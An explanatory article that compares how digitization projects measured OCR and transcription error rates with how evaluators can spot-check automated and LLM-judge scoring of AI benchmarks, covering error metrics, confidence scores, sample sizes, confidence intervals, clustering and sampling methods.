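# Spot-checking automated AI evaluation scores: what the proofreading of OCR text can and cannot teach

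## What is being compared?

People spot-check an automated process to estimate how many mistakes it has left in its output. They compare a sample of the output with its source and count the mismatches. Libraries and archives do this with the text that software produces from scanned books and newspapers. Organisations that test AI models do something similar with test scores, because software often grades the models' answers without a person looking at each one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to validate such scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

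The resemblance suggests that AI evaluators could learn from the digitization projects. No one appears to have tested that idea directly, so the case for it depends on comparing two literatures, beginning with the inputs and outputs of each process.

### From a printed sentence to text

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a page image into machine-readable text. OCR-D, a German initiative for the OCR of historical prints, uses the example "der Mann steht an der Ampel" ("the man is standing at the traffic light"). After scanning, this sentence is only a pattern of dark and light dots. *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness* (Tanner, Muñoz and Ros, 2009) explains how OCR software turns a page image into text. The software divides the page into blocks of text, the blocks into lines, the lines into words and the words into characters. It matches each shape against a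 stored set of characters from many fonts and languages, then compares the assembled word with a dictionary.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the software mistakes two columns for one, it joins the first line of the left column to the first line of the right, and the text comes out scrambled even though every letter is correct. In the sample sentence, the software misread letters and produced "cer Mann fteht an der Ampel".

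Putting a number on the damage requires a correct version to compare with. People in the field call it the ground truth, and for OCR it consists of page images together with transcriptions made by hand. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Here it is 2, since "c" must become "d" and "f" must become "s". The character error rate (CER) divides the edit distance by the length of the ground truth, which is 27 characters with spaces:

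CER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / characters in the ground truth = 2 / 27 ≈ 7.4%

The word error rate (WER) applies the same idea to whole words. Two of the six words are wrong, so the WER is 2 / 6, or about 33%.

Character accuracy and word accuracy describe the same text, but neither determines the other. Tanner and colleagues imagine a newspaper page of 1,000 five-letter words on which the software gets 90% of the characters right. The page has 900 correct words if the 500 wrong characters are confined to 100 words, but only 500 if each wrong character falls in a different word.

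Even the CER has several versions, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted and what it was divided by. Suppose specks on the paper turn the two-letter word "an" into "an.,:". The three extra marks count as three edits against a length of two, which gives an error rate of 150%. OCR-D prefers a normalized rate, which divides the edits by the sum of the edits and the correct characters. By that measure, the same word has an error rate of 60%. Partly for such reasons, Neudecker, Baierer and colleagues (2021) warn that commonly used error rates are often not directly comparable.

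### Who makes the ground truth

People type the reference text, and they make mistakes too. The usual remedy is double-keying, in which two people type the same text independently and a comparison shows where their versions differ. The method relies on two people being unlikely to make the same mistake, as Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken note in *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying*. If both typists misread a word in the same way, the comparison misses it. For the Old Bailey Online, a collection of London trial records, a third person settled the differences between the two typists. Crymble (2013), who worked with 51 million words of the collection, still guessed that about one mistake remained in every 4,000 words.

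Some projects double-key everything. The Text Creation Partnership's *The results of keying instead of OCR* explains that choice for early printed books. OCR fails almost entirely on those from before 1700. Other projects double-key only a sample and use it to judge the OCR text of the rest. Tanner and colleagues did this for British newspapers and assumed, for their analysis, that the re-keyed text was correct. Ground truth in this sense is a version that people have agreed to trust after preparing it more carefully than the text they are measuring.

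### Correcting a text and estimating its errors

A proofreader who corrects a book compares every line with the page image and fixes the errors. In a spot-check, people make the same comparison on a sample to estimate the residual error rate, which is the share of units still wrong after automated processing. In OCR text, the units may be characters, words or pages. In an AI evaluation, they are scores.

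Yeates, who managed the digitization of English Place Name Survey volumes at a centre in Belfast, reported 346 character errors in the OCR text of 40 pages averaging 4,000 characters each. That is an error rate of 0.22%, or between eight and nine errors a page. If the other pages resemble those 40, a 300-page volume contains roughly 2,600 errors. The calculation doesn't show where they are, and correcting the 346 would leave most of them in place.

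Projects settle for estimating the error rate because correcting the text is expensive. CHNM's *Becoming Digital*, a guide to putting historical materials online, very roughly estimates that going from uncorrected OCR to 99.995% accuracy multiplies the cost of digitization by eight to ten. Projects can also combine measurement with improvement, as Haaf and colleagues did when they had 22 people proofread a sample of a large German corpus to measure its error rate and find out how to prevent such errors.

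Whichever the aim, the checker needs the source at hand. Old German type has a long form of the letter s, "ſ", which differs from "f" by little more than a stroke. One of the mistakes that Haaf and colleagues list is "Luſt" for "Luft", which turns "air" into "desire". Both are good German words, and a reader who has only the transcription may see nothing amiss. An error like this is a plausible error: the record looks normal, and only comparison with the source reveals the fault. (A record is one converted item, such as a page or passage of text, or one scored response in an AI evaluation.)

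### From a model's response to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for AI models. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can be used to run one. UK AISI's *Tutorial* divides an evaluation into three parts: a dataset of questions, usually with target answers; a solver, which gets a response from the model; and a scorer, which grades that response.

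Suppose a question asks how many pens there are in six boxes of seven, and the instructions require a last line that begins with "ANSWER:". The tested model writes out its working and ends with "ANSWER: 42". A parser, a fixed rule or small program that extracts the final answer, takes the 42 from that line. The scorer compares it with the target, also 42, and records a 1 for a correct response. An incorrect response would get a 0. The benchmark score is the average over all the questions, so 700 ones and 300 zeros make 70%.

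Now suppose the model ends with "so there are 42 pens" and leaves out the required line, so the parser finds nothing to extract. According to UK AISI's *Scorers*, Inspect's pattern-matching scorers then mark the response incorrect, and it contributes 0 to the average, just as a wrong number would. The software records the reason as "invalid_response_format", but someone who looks only at the average won't see it. A looser parser, such as the example in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* that takes the last number in the response, would correctly extract 42 here, but it would extract 6 from "there are 42 pens, in 6 boxes".

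Many answers can't be graded by any such rule. "2x+3" and "3+2x" are the same expression written as different strings, and there are many acceptable ways to advise someone on storing passwords. For these answers, evaluators use a language model, called a judge, to assess whether a response is correct or good. In the usual arrangement, which UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes, the judge receives the question, the response and a criterion, writes out some reasoning, and ends with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. A parser then extracts the grade.

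So an evaluation that uses a judge still needs a parser, but at a later point. When there is only one judge and the parser finds no grade in its output, Inspect leaves the record unscored and excludes it from the average, which makes the sample smaller. But it counts a missing answer line in the tested model's response as a zero, which lowers the model's average.

This also changes what a human checker has to compare. Checking a parser is close to proofreading, because the checker compares the extracted answer with the full response, much as a proofreader compares the text with the page. To check a judge, the checker has to decide independently whether the response is right and compare that decision with the judge's, with no page image to consult. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats human evaluation as the ground truth and assumes that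 people either agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving their disagreements. The third person at the Old Bailey Online also resolved disagreements, but could go back to the page.

### Four kinds of error

A score can be wrong, or a model can earn a zero, for quite different reasons.

- A source error is a fault already present in what is being converted or compared against. An 1811 printing of Fouqué's *Undine* has the misprint "drs" for "des", and an answer key may give 41 pens where the right answer is 42.
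- A conversion error is a mismatch between a record and its source, such as "fteht" for "steht", or 6 extracted from a response whose answer was 42.
- A judging error is a wrong verdict on a correctly extracted response, as when a judge rejects "3+2x" because the key has "2x+3".
- A tested-model error is a real mistake by the AI model under evaluation, such as an answer of 48 pens. The score exists to count these.

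Transcription and AI evaluation have different standards for handling errors in the source. Haaf and colleagues counted it as a transcription error when a typist silently corrected "drs" to "des", but not when a typist copied the misprint, because the aim was fidelity to the page. In AI evaluation, a scorer that follows a wrong answer key gives a wrong score.

"Model error" can mean that the tested model answered badly, which is a finding, or that the judge model graded badly, which is a fault in the measurement. The same model can make both errors, because Inspect's model-graded scorers use the tested model to grade its own answers unless the evaluator names a separate judge. The International Network's guidance is that evaluators should keep logs of both the tested model's work on its tasks and the judge's grading. A checker needs both to tell whether the answer or the grading was wrong.

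### Two questions about a sampled check

Whether a sampled check yields a trustworthy error rate for automated scoring depends on how many records people check, how they choose them, and how many of the errors in those records they notice.

A scorer's error rate alone doesn't determine how far off the benchmark score is. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the scorer gets 100 of the scores wrong, an error rate of 10%. If all 100 are right answers that received a zero, the benchmark score is 60%. If all 100 are wrong answers that received a one, it is 80%. If there are 50 of each, it is 70%, which is correct even though one record in ten is wrong. Lee and colleagues point out more generally that the share of responses a judge marks correct usually differs from the true accuracy. In their extreme case, a judge accepts every response and so gives every model a score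 of 100%.

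## How did digitization projects measure their errors?

Teams from six large projects in the United States, Britain and Germany have described how they measured the quality of digitized books and newspapers. Those that measured character errors found rates from about one character in four to about one in 11,000. Much of that gap comes from the age of the print and whether software or typists produced the text, but some comes from which pages the checkers chose to look at and what they counted as an error.

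### Reading a sample against the page

Making of America is a collection of about 1,600 books and 50,000 journal articles that the University of Michigan and Cornell University began digitizing in 1996. Michigan ran about 630,000 page images through OCR software with little human intervention, then needed to know which pages were good enough to put online. In *Measuring the Accuracy of the OCR in the Making of America*, Bicknese (1998) looked for a way to tell without checking every page, which would have taken more than 50,000 hours at about five minutes per page.

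Bicknese sampled only the books, first drawing titles at random and then drawing 5% of the pages in each chosen title. The share of titles drawn fell with length, from 5% of those under 100 pages to 0.5% of those over 500. Bicknese printed the resulting 165 pages and compared them with the originals word by word.

If the page drawn was front matter, a table, an illustration or an advertisement, Bicknese used the next suitable page instead, because OCR predictably does badly on such material. Bicknese also excluded running heads. The results therefore apply to ordinary text in the books, and they probably overstate the accuracy of the collection as a whole.

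Bicknese called a page "reasonably accurate" if the software got at least 99% of its characters right. On a typical page of 2,500 characters, that allows up to 25 errors. Of the 165 pages, 147 (89%) met the standard. Those 147 had an average accuracy of 99.85%, or about four errors a page. But that average leaves out the 18 pages that failed, so it overstates the accuracy of the whole sample.

### Confidence scores as a filter

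OCR software often supplies a confidence score with its text, meant to indicate how likely the reading is to be right. Michigan used Prime OCR, which scored each page from 100 (total failure) to 900 (perfect). If the scores were reliable, Michigan could publish the pages above some cut-off and set the rest aside for correction. Bicknese tried five cut-offs on the 165 pages. In the table, a good page has at least 99% of its characters right.

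| Cut-off | Pages accepted | Bad pages among them | Good pages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 148 | 3 | 2 |
| 860 | 143 | 2 | 6 |
| 870 | 138 | 2 | 11 |
| 880 | 128 | 1 | 20 |
| 890 | 92 | 0 | 55 |

Bicknese recommended a cut-off of 880. At that level the filter accepts 128 pages, only one of which is bad. It rejects 37 pages, 17 bad and 20 good, so more than half of the pages set aside for correction already meet the standard. Raising the cut-off to 890 rejects the last bad page, along with another 35 good ones.

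The counts are more reliable than some of the percentages that accompany them. Bicknese writes that, at scores of 850 or above, pages with less than 99% accuracy made up "16.7% of the sample". In fact, 3 of the 148 accepted pages were bad, or 2%. The 16.7% is 3 out of the 18 bad pages in the whole sample. Michigan can use it to see what share of the bad pages the filter lets through, but a reader of the published pages wants to know what share of those pages is bad. Evaluators validating a judge model can likewise confuse the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts with the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

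The evidence for the cut-off is also weaker than the table suggests. The sample had only 18 bad pages, and Bicknese chose and tested the cut-off on the same pages, so it might have done worse on a fresh sample. Bicknese also examined the pages in the chosen titles that scored 750 or less, and most of them were blank or contained an illustration. A low score often meant that a page had little text, and Michigan could recognize such pages by their low character count.

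Libraries still use confidence scores, now on a much larger scale. Bubula, Baierer and colleagues (2025), in *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, tested them at the Berlin State Library before applying them to almost 5 million pages. They ran several OCR programs on sets of pages that already had ground truth and compared the word confidence scores with the word error rates. They reported the correlation between the two, where −1 means that the error rate falls in a perfectly straight line as confidence rises and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship.

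For Tesseract, one of the most widely used programs, the correlation was between −0.84 and −0.95 on three sets of pages. It was weaker for other programs. On a set of 75 Belgian newspaper pages, the correlation was −0.95 for Tesseract but only −0.39 for a program called Kraken. The pages were the same, so the difference came from the software and how it calculates its scores. A library can't assume that a method that worked with one program will work with another.

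Even with Tesseract, the same score can go with very different error rates. Bubula and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of pages, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

Belgian newspapers: word error rate = 1.045 − 1.234 × confidence

Berlin State Library pages: word error rate = 1.565 − 1.652 × confidence

At a confidence of 0.8, the first line gives about 6% of words wrong and the second about 24%. The sets differ in material and in the recognition model that Tesseract used. The model for the Berlin pages was converted from an earlier version of the program.

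The researchers then collected confidence scores for the 5 million pages, which come from about 47,000 documents printed between 1456 and 2000. The average word confidence was 0.785. This isn't the percentage of correct words, which is unknown because there is no ground truth for the collection as a whole. If the line for the Berlin pages held for the whole collection, this average would mean that about 27% of the words were wrong.

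Average confidence also rose from 0.665 for books of the 15th century to 0.883 for those of the 20th. Better printing probably explains part of the rise, but the main Tesseract model had an advantage on later books because its training data consisted of artificial samples of 19th- and 20th-century type. Bubula and colleagues point this out and call their choice of model suboptimal in hindsight.

Confidence scores can help a library decide which pages to correct first. To turn the scores into an error rate, the library still needs people to check a sample of the same kind of material, processed with the same software.

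### Characters, words, or the words people search for

The British Library wanted to know how well people could search its 19th-century newspapers, a collection of 48 titles and more than 2 million pages. Tanner and colleagues sampled roughly 1% of the pages. On each page they selected two passages, one in the upper left and one in the lower right, and had typists double-key 100 words from each, about 4 million words in all. A program then compared the typed words with the OCR text, ignoring punctuation because it had caused too many false mismatches.

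Tanner and colleagues deliberately chose passages from among the clearest on the page and avoided tables, lists and graphics where they could. They wanted a "high water mark", a level of accuracy that the OCR text was unlikely to exceed, so that the library would know the best it could expect from its search engine. The collection's average accuracy is probably lower than their figures, and the study gives no way of telling by how much.

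They counted five things in both these newspapers and the Burney Collection of 17th- and 18th-century newspapers. "Significant words" are those left after removing about 150 common ones such as "the" and "he". A number group is a figure such as a price or a date.

| Share the software got right | 19th-century newspapers | Burney Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| Words | 78% | 65% |
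| Significant words | 68.4% | 48.4% |
| Significant words with a capital letter | 63.4% | 47.4% |
| Number groups | 64.1% | 59.3% |

If the library had set a target of 80% accuracy for the 19th-century papers, it would have met the target on characters, narrowly missed it on words and clearly missed it on significant words. Two thirds of the individual newspapers averaged above 80% on characters, but only half did on words and a quarter on significant words.

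One likely reason is that significant words tend to be longer, which gives the software more chances to make a mistake. Many are also names, which may not be in its dictionary, and names are often what people look for in old newspapers. A collection can therefore have high character accuracy and still give its users poor results.

How much this matters depends on the use. In the experience of Tanner and colleagues, a search engine that tolerates small spelling differences still finds more than 95% of what it should when word accuracy is above 80%, but search gets worse quickly below that. Search tolerates errors partly because an important name usually occurs several times in a story. If a historian is counting how often a name occurs, however, every misread occurrence can change the count.

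AI evaluators face a similar choice. The share of correct scores over a whole benchmark is easy to report, but if the scoring errors are concentrated in the few questions that separate two models, that share will make the comparison look more reliable than it is.

### How accurate is OCR now?

The figures from 1998 and 2009 are out of date because OCR software has improved. Tanner and colleagues wrote in 2009 that OCR on anything printed before 1900 would be fortunate to exceed 85% character accuracy. Fleischhacker, Kern and Göderle (2025), whose results Bubula and colleagues cite, worked on a printed serial with complex layouts and reduced the character error rate to 4.33%, a character accuracy of almost 96%.

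One study found errors in 4.33% of characters and 21.1% of words. The British Library's software got far more characters wrong in its newspapers, about 16%, but a similar share of words, 22%. This is probably because the errors were spread differently. If words have about five letters and every wrong character falls in a different word, a character error rate of 4.33% produces a word error rate of roughly 22%. In the British newspapers, many of the errors must have clustered in the same badly damaged words. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different material and counting rules.

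OCR accuracy in 2025 and 2026 varies with the print, the layout and the condition of the page, so no single figure summarizes it. Bubula and colleagues note that the field still lacks transparent reporting of error rates for historical documents. As rules of thumb, they treat a character error rate below 10% as a sign of high quality and a word error rate of 20% or less as acceptable. These thresholds are lenient because they come from uses such as full-text search.

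### Measuring text that people typed

Careful typists make so few errors that measuring their error rate requires reading a lot of text. Companies that sell double-keying advertise accuracy rates of 99.95% to 99.98%, usually based on small samples. Haaf and colleagues wanted better evidence for the Deutsches Textarchiv (German Text Archive), most of which was double-keyed. They divided the corpus into 24 categories by genre, typeface and twenty-year period, and drew several hundred thousand characters from each. The sample contained more than 9.9 million characters on 7,208 pages from 170 books.

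Over two three-month phases, the 22 proofreaders compared these pages with the page images and filed a ticket for every fault they noticed. They filed 2,758 tickets, but only 830 were for transcription errors. The others included wrong structural tags, display problems and misprints in the original books. Counting every ticket as a transcription error would have more than tripled the typists' error count.

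The reported accuracy is 99.9909%, which is better than the companies promise. That is about 9.1 errors per 100,000 characters, while 830 errors in 9.9 million characters is 8.4 per 100,000. The figures differ because Haaf and colleagues calculated the accuracy from edit distances. When a typist wrote "mm" for "nun", the proofreader filed one ticket, but correcting it takes three single-character edits. Haaf and colleagues also give the rate as 11 errors per 100,000 characters, which matches neither calculation and looks like a slip.

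Error rates varied widely between periods. The reported accuracy implies about 28 errors per 100,000 characters for books from 1780 to 1799, and fewer than 3 for books from 1840 to 1859. The worst category was fiction from 1780 to 1799 in Fraktur, the old German blackletter type, with about 51. It was the only one of the 24 categories to miss the advertised minimum accuracy of 99.95%. These rates include only the errors the proofreaders noticed, so the true rates are at least a little higher.

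The Text Creation Partnership, which had typists key early English books, used sampling to decide whether to accept each book. The University of Michigan's *Minimum standards for text capture* sets out the rule: no more than one error in 20,000 characters, or 99.995% accuracy, verified by proofreading at least 5% of the text. If a text fails, the supplier has to correct it or type it again. In practice, according to the Text Creation Partnership's *OVERVIEW of EEBO processing at Michigan and Oxford*, a reviewer printed out about 5% of a book, or five pages if that was more, and compared the printout with the page images on screen. (EEBO stands for Early English Books Online, the collection that supplied the images.)

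The two projects counted errors so differently that comparing their figures means little. One error in 20,000 is 5 per 100,000. If the counts were comparable, the Deutsches Textarchiv would miss this standard on average, and only its texts from 1840 onwards would meet it.

The Text Creation Partnership's *Proofing EEBO materials (unbatched files)* tells reviewers to separate "inexcusable" errors, which the typist should have avoided, from those caused by a defect in the original. Only inexcusable errors and perfectly legible letters that the typist marked as illegible count towards the error limit. Reviewers usually overlook one error per book. They also usually accept very short books whatever their error count, because in checking them they have effectively proofread the whole text.

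Some of these rules exist because of the incentives they create. If only wrong letters counted as errors, a typing company could protect itself by marking every doubtful letter as illegible, leaving the library with a text full of gaps. Michigan wanted typists to guess, so it treats a needless "illegible" mark as an inexcusable error and a bad guess at a damaged letter as an excusable one. It may also let a brilliant guess offset a minor error elsewhere. Other rules are just conventions. A missing word usually counts as one error, however long it is, whereas an edit distance would count every letter.

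The Text Creation Partnership tells its readers that the keyed text is 99.995% accurate, or one error in 20,000 characters. Given how reviewers counted, this figure measures how accurately typists transcribed what they could reasonably be expected to read. A badly printed book may differ from its transcription far more often. The error counts from rejected books are not good estimates either, because reviewers could stop proofreading once a book had clearly failed.

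### Rating how bad an error is

Counting treats every error alike, although an unreadable page is a much worse problem for a reader than a slightly crooked one. HathiTrust, a digital library that held 10.4 million volumes in 2012, needed to know whether its scans could be used in place of the printed books. Conway and Bronicki (2012), in *Error Metrics for Large-Scale Digitization*, therefore had people rate the severity of each fault. They studied page images rather than OCR text, but a blurred or cropped image also introduces errors into any OCR text produced from it.

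The project drew four random samples of 1,000 volumes each. One contained English-language books and serials published by 1923 and scanned by Google, and another contained works in non-Roman scripts. In each volume, a program started at a random point near the front and selected about 100 pages at regular intervals through to the back. Conway and Bronicki included front matter and illustrations, which Bicknese had left out. The four samples produced 356,217 page images.

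Trained coders checked each image for eleven possible faults, such as blur, broken letters and cropped text, and rated each fault from 0 to 5. A rating of 1 meant the fault had a negligible effect on the content. At 2 it clearly changed the appearance of the page but hardly affected reading, and at 3 it clearly made reading harder. At 4 the reader could barely decipher the affected area and had to infer much of it. The coders' instructions were to "code what you see" and not to speculate about whether the book, the scanner or later processing had caused the fault.

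Two people may rate the same page differently, so the project had several coders rate the same volumes and tested whether they agreed. For this purpose it reduced the scale to two values, severe and not severe, and calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When serious faults are rare, a simple percentage of agreement makes coders look more consistent than they are. Suppose two coders each call 10% of pages severe and agree on 91% of pages. If they had assigned the same ratings at random, they would still have agreed on 82% (both "severe" on 1% of pages and both "not severe" on 81%). Kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Conway and Bronicki used their own results to improve training and to set a minimum level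 of consistency.

*OCR-Quality* (2025), a more recent dataset of human judgements, applies severity ratings to OCR text itself. Annotators saw the page image and the text side by side and scored the whole text from 1 (excellent) to 4 (poor). Text with small mistakes in punctuation or spacing still gets a 2, while text with missing paragraphs gets a 3 or 4. This is quicker than counting character errors, and it captures whether the text is usable. However, a single score doesn't record which faults the annotator saw, whereas the HathiTrust coders rated each kind separately.

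When errors are graded by severity, the assessment of a collection depends on how severe a fault must be to count. Conway reported in *Surrogacy and Image Error* (2013) that only a minority of HathiTrust volumes were free of error if even very slight faults counted. Near-fatal errors were very rare and scattered at random, except in Asian-language books scanned by Google.

The result also depends on whether one counts pages or volumes. *An alarmingly casual indifference to accuracy and authenticity*, a post on the library blog Free Government Information, cites another finding from Conway's research: a quarter of 1,000 volumes had at least one unreadable page image, and only 64.9% were good enough to reliably replace the printed book. Near-fatal errors could still be rare per page. If one page in 1,000 is unreadable and the bad pages are scattered at random, about a third of all 400-page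 volumes will contain at least one.

An automated check of HathiTrust's OCR text shows the same effect. Researchers compared the text of about 256,000 volumes with a dictionary, and Free Government Information reports that they found errors in 84.9% of the volumes but on only 11% of the pages. Both figures may be too low, because a dictionary check misses errors that form real words. Still, someone who wants to quote a single passage would draw a different conclusion from these figures than someone who wants a complete and correct book.

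A sample of pages from a scanned book may well fail to show that a page is missing, because the missing page can't be in the sample. Conway and Bronicki therefore ran a separate check, in which coders went through 2,000 of the sampled volumes from beginning to end, almost 692,000 page images in all. The coders looked for pages that were missing, duplicated, out of order, fully obscured or not part of the original book. They recorded each fault as present or absent, with no severity rating. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be to compare the list of questions with the list of scores, since a sample drawn only from scored responses can't include those that never received a score.

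## How large must the sample be, and how should it be drawn?

Suppose people check a sample of 300 scores from an evaluation against the models' responses and find 15 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Another 300 scores would probably give a slightly different rate, so the checkers need to know how far their 5% could be from the rate among all the scores.

### The margin around an error rate

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate. A sound method for calculating 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. The textbook method for a proportion, the Wald interval, needs only the number of records checked (n) and the share of them that were wrong (p):

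p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 15 errors in 300 records, this gives 5% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, or 2.5% to 7.5%.

The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If the checkers find no errors in 300 records, p is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the scorer never makes errors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested this formula, which gives the Wald interval, on simulated data. With fewer than 50 records and a true accuracy close to 100%, some of the 95% intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time or less.

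Three alternatives, the Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals, did much better. Agresti-Coull, the simplest, adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula. For 15 errors in 300, the Wilson interval is 3.1% to 8.1%, close to the Wald result. The two intervals differ more in small samples. In one of Anglin's examples, with 30 records and an estimate of 88%, the upper limit is 99.6% for the Wald interval and 95.5% for the Wilson interval.

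Anglin also calculated how many records a given margin requires. These are the figures for a 95% Agresti-Coull interval, restated as error rates:

| True error rate | Records for ±5 points | Records for ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 314 |
| 10% | 145 | 562 |
| 20% | 245 | 983 |

Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many records. The size of the collection hardly matters, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A random sample of 300 records is about as informative for a collection of 10 million scores as for one of 10,000.

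### When the checkers find no errors

If each record independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that all n records in a sample are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 records it is 0.99%. A handy approximation, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of records, which gives 1% here. (The upper end of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly higher, at 1.2%, because it allows for a chance of 2.5% instead of 5%.)

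Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A tester who wants less than a 5% chance of passing a model that misbehaves in 1% of trials needs 299 trials without a failure.

The rule also shows that a small sample is weak evidence that a book meets a very strict standard. To show with 95% confidence that a book met the Text Creation Partnership's limit of one error in 20,000 characters, a reviewer would have needed to find no errors in 60,000 characters. The usual 5% sample is that long only if the book has at least 1.2 million characters. In a book of 400,000 characters, an error-free 5% sample rules out only error rates above 3 in 20,000, three times the limit.

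Small samples usually miss rare errors. If 1 record in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing no errors, even though an archive of a million records would have 1,000 of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, checkers would need to read about 3,000 records, and more if they overlook some errors.

A clean result doesn't distinguish well between low rates either. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and two possible harm rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The test would produce a clean result about 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

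### When errors come in clusters

These calculations treat each record as a separate piece of evidence. But OCR errors cluster in badly printed books, and scoring errors cluster in particular tasks, models or output formats. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that answer extraction failed for 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B-It's Korean responses but only 13.33% of its English ones. In *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, faults in the software that connected five models to the test made all their multiple-choice answers unparseable, so checking more than a few of those records would have revealed little else.

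Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

If ρ is 0, an error on one attempt at a task says nothing about the other attempts. If ρ is 1, the scores for a task are either all right or all wrong. For clusters of m records each, the design effect shows how much clustering inflates the variance of the estimate:

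design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent records that would carry the same information. Suppose the 300 records are 10 attempts at each of 30 tasks, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the effective sample size is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. If the checkers find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5%, compared with 1% for 300 independent records. The table shows how this bound depends on ρ.

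| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 33 | 8.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

A clean sample shows no variation between or within tasks, so the evaluator can't estimate ρ from it and has to take a value from elsewhere. The available evidence is indirect. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), AI agents, which use tools and work in several steps, attempted each question many times, usually 64. The correlation between scores on the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on one benchmark and from 0.50 to 0.71 on another. But scores correlate partly because some questions are harder than others, and scoring errors could be more or less clustered than the scores.

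In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge each response ten times, and analysed the truly correct and truly incorrect responses separately. Within either group, two verdicts can differ only if one of them is wrong, so the correlation between verdicts is a correlation between errors. On the part of the test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the correlation between verdicts on the same response was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of repeated verdicts can carry more information than two independent ones. These correlations are probably higher than those in a spot-check, because judging one response ten times is more repetitive than judging ten different responses to the same task.

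Clustering can also be much stronger than in the example, or almost absent. The questions in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, are variants generated from a limited set of rules, about 45 per rule. Scores on questions from the same rule were correlated at about 0.9, so the design effect was about 40. This left an effective sample of about 130 and widened the margin around a score of 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no clustering effect in data from Arena, where people compare two models' answers, because prompts almost never repeat.

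When there are few clusters, adjusting for the design effect alone isn't enough, because the evaluator has seen too few of them to know how much they vary. Anglin recommends a further correction, which lowers the effective sample from about 55 to 50 with 30 tasks and would halve the effective sample with only 5.

The best remedy is to spread the sample over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of attempts, an estimate is most precise when each attempt comes from a different task. With ρ still at 0.5, three attempts at each of 100 tasks give a design effect of 2 and an upper bound of 2%, while one attempt at each of 300 tasks brings the bound back to 1%.

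All this matters if the evaluator wants to generalize to other tasks. If the 300 records are the whole evaluation, the evaluator can check them all and count the errors, with nothing left to estimate. The 5% bound applies to the wider set that the 30 tasks came from.

### Four ways to choose the records

In simple random sampling, every record has the same chance of selection, whatever else is in the sample. The German Research Foundation (DFG) recommended this method for checking digitized text in its 2016 guidelines. Under these guidelines, a random number generator picks 500 positions, such as page 15, line 24, character 7, and a person compares each character with the page.

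Checking characters at random positions keeps the checker from choosing convenient pages, as Neudecker, Zaczynska and colleagues (2021) note in *Methoden und Metriken zur Messung von OCR-Qualität für die Kuratierung von Daten*. But a checker who looks at isolated characters won't notice that the software has put two columns in the wrong order, and an error in a headline counts no more than one in an advertisement. The university library in Halle used this method from 2013 to 2018 and then switched to transcribed reference pages, according to Hartwig (2025).

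The equivalent in an evaluation is to number all the scores and have a program pick some at random. Zhang and Martinez took 100 of their test items this way from a set in which 29% of the responses were correct. In their sample, 24% were correct, a difference that chance commonly produces with 100 items.

Systematic sampling takes records at a fixed interval from a random start. Conway and Bronicki set the interval by dividing the number of images in a HathiTrust volume by 100, and started somewhere between image 1 and image 10. This spreads the sample through the book, but the start should fall within the first interval. In a volume of 400 images the interval is 4, so a start at image 10 skips the opening pages and gives them a smaller chance of selection than later ones.

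An evaluator can likewise take every tenth score from a log. But if the log cycles through ten models in a fixed order, all the sampled scores will belong to the same model. Shuffling the log first avoids the problem.

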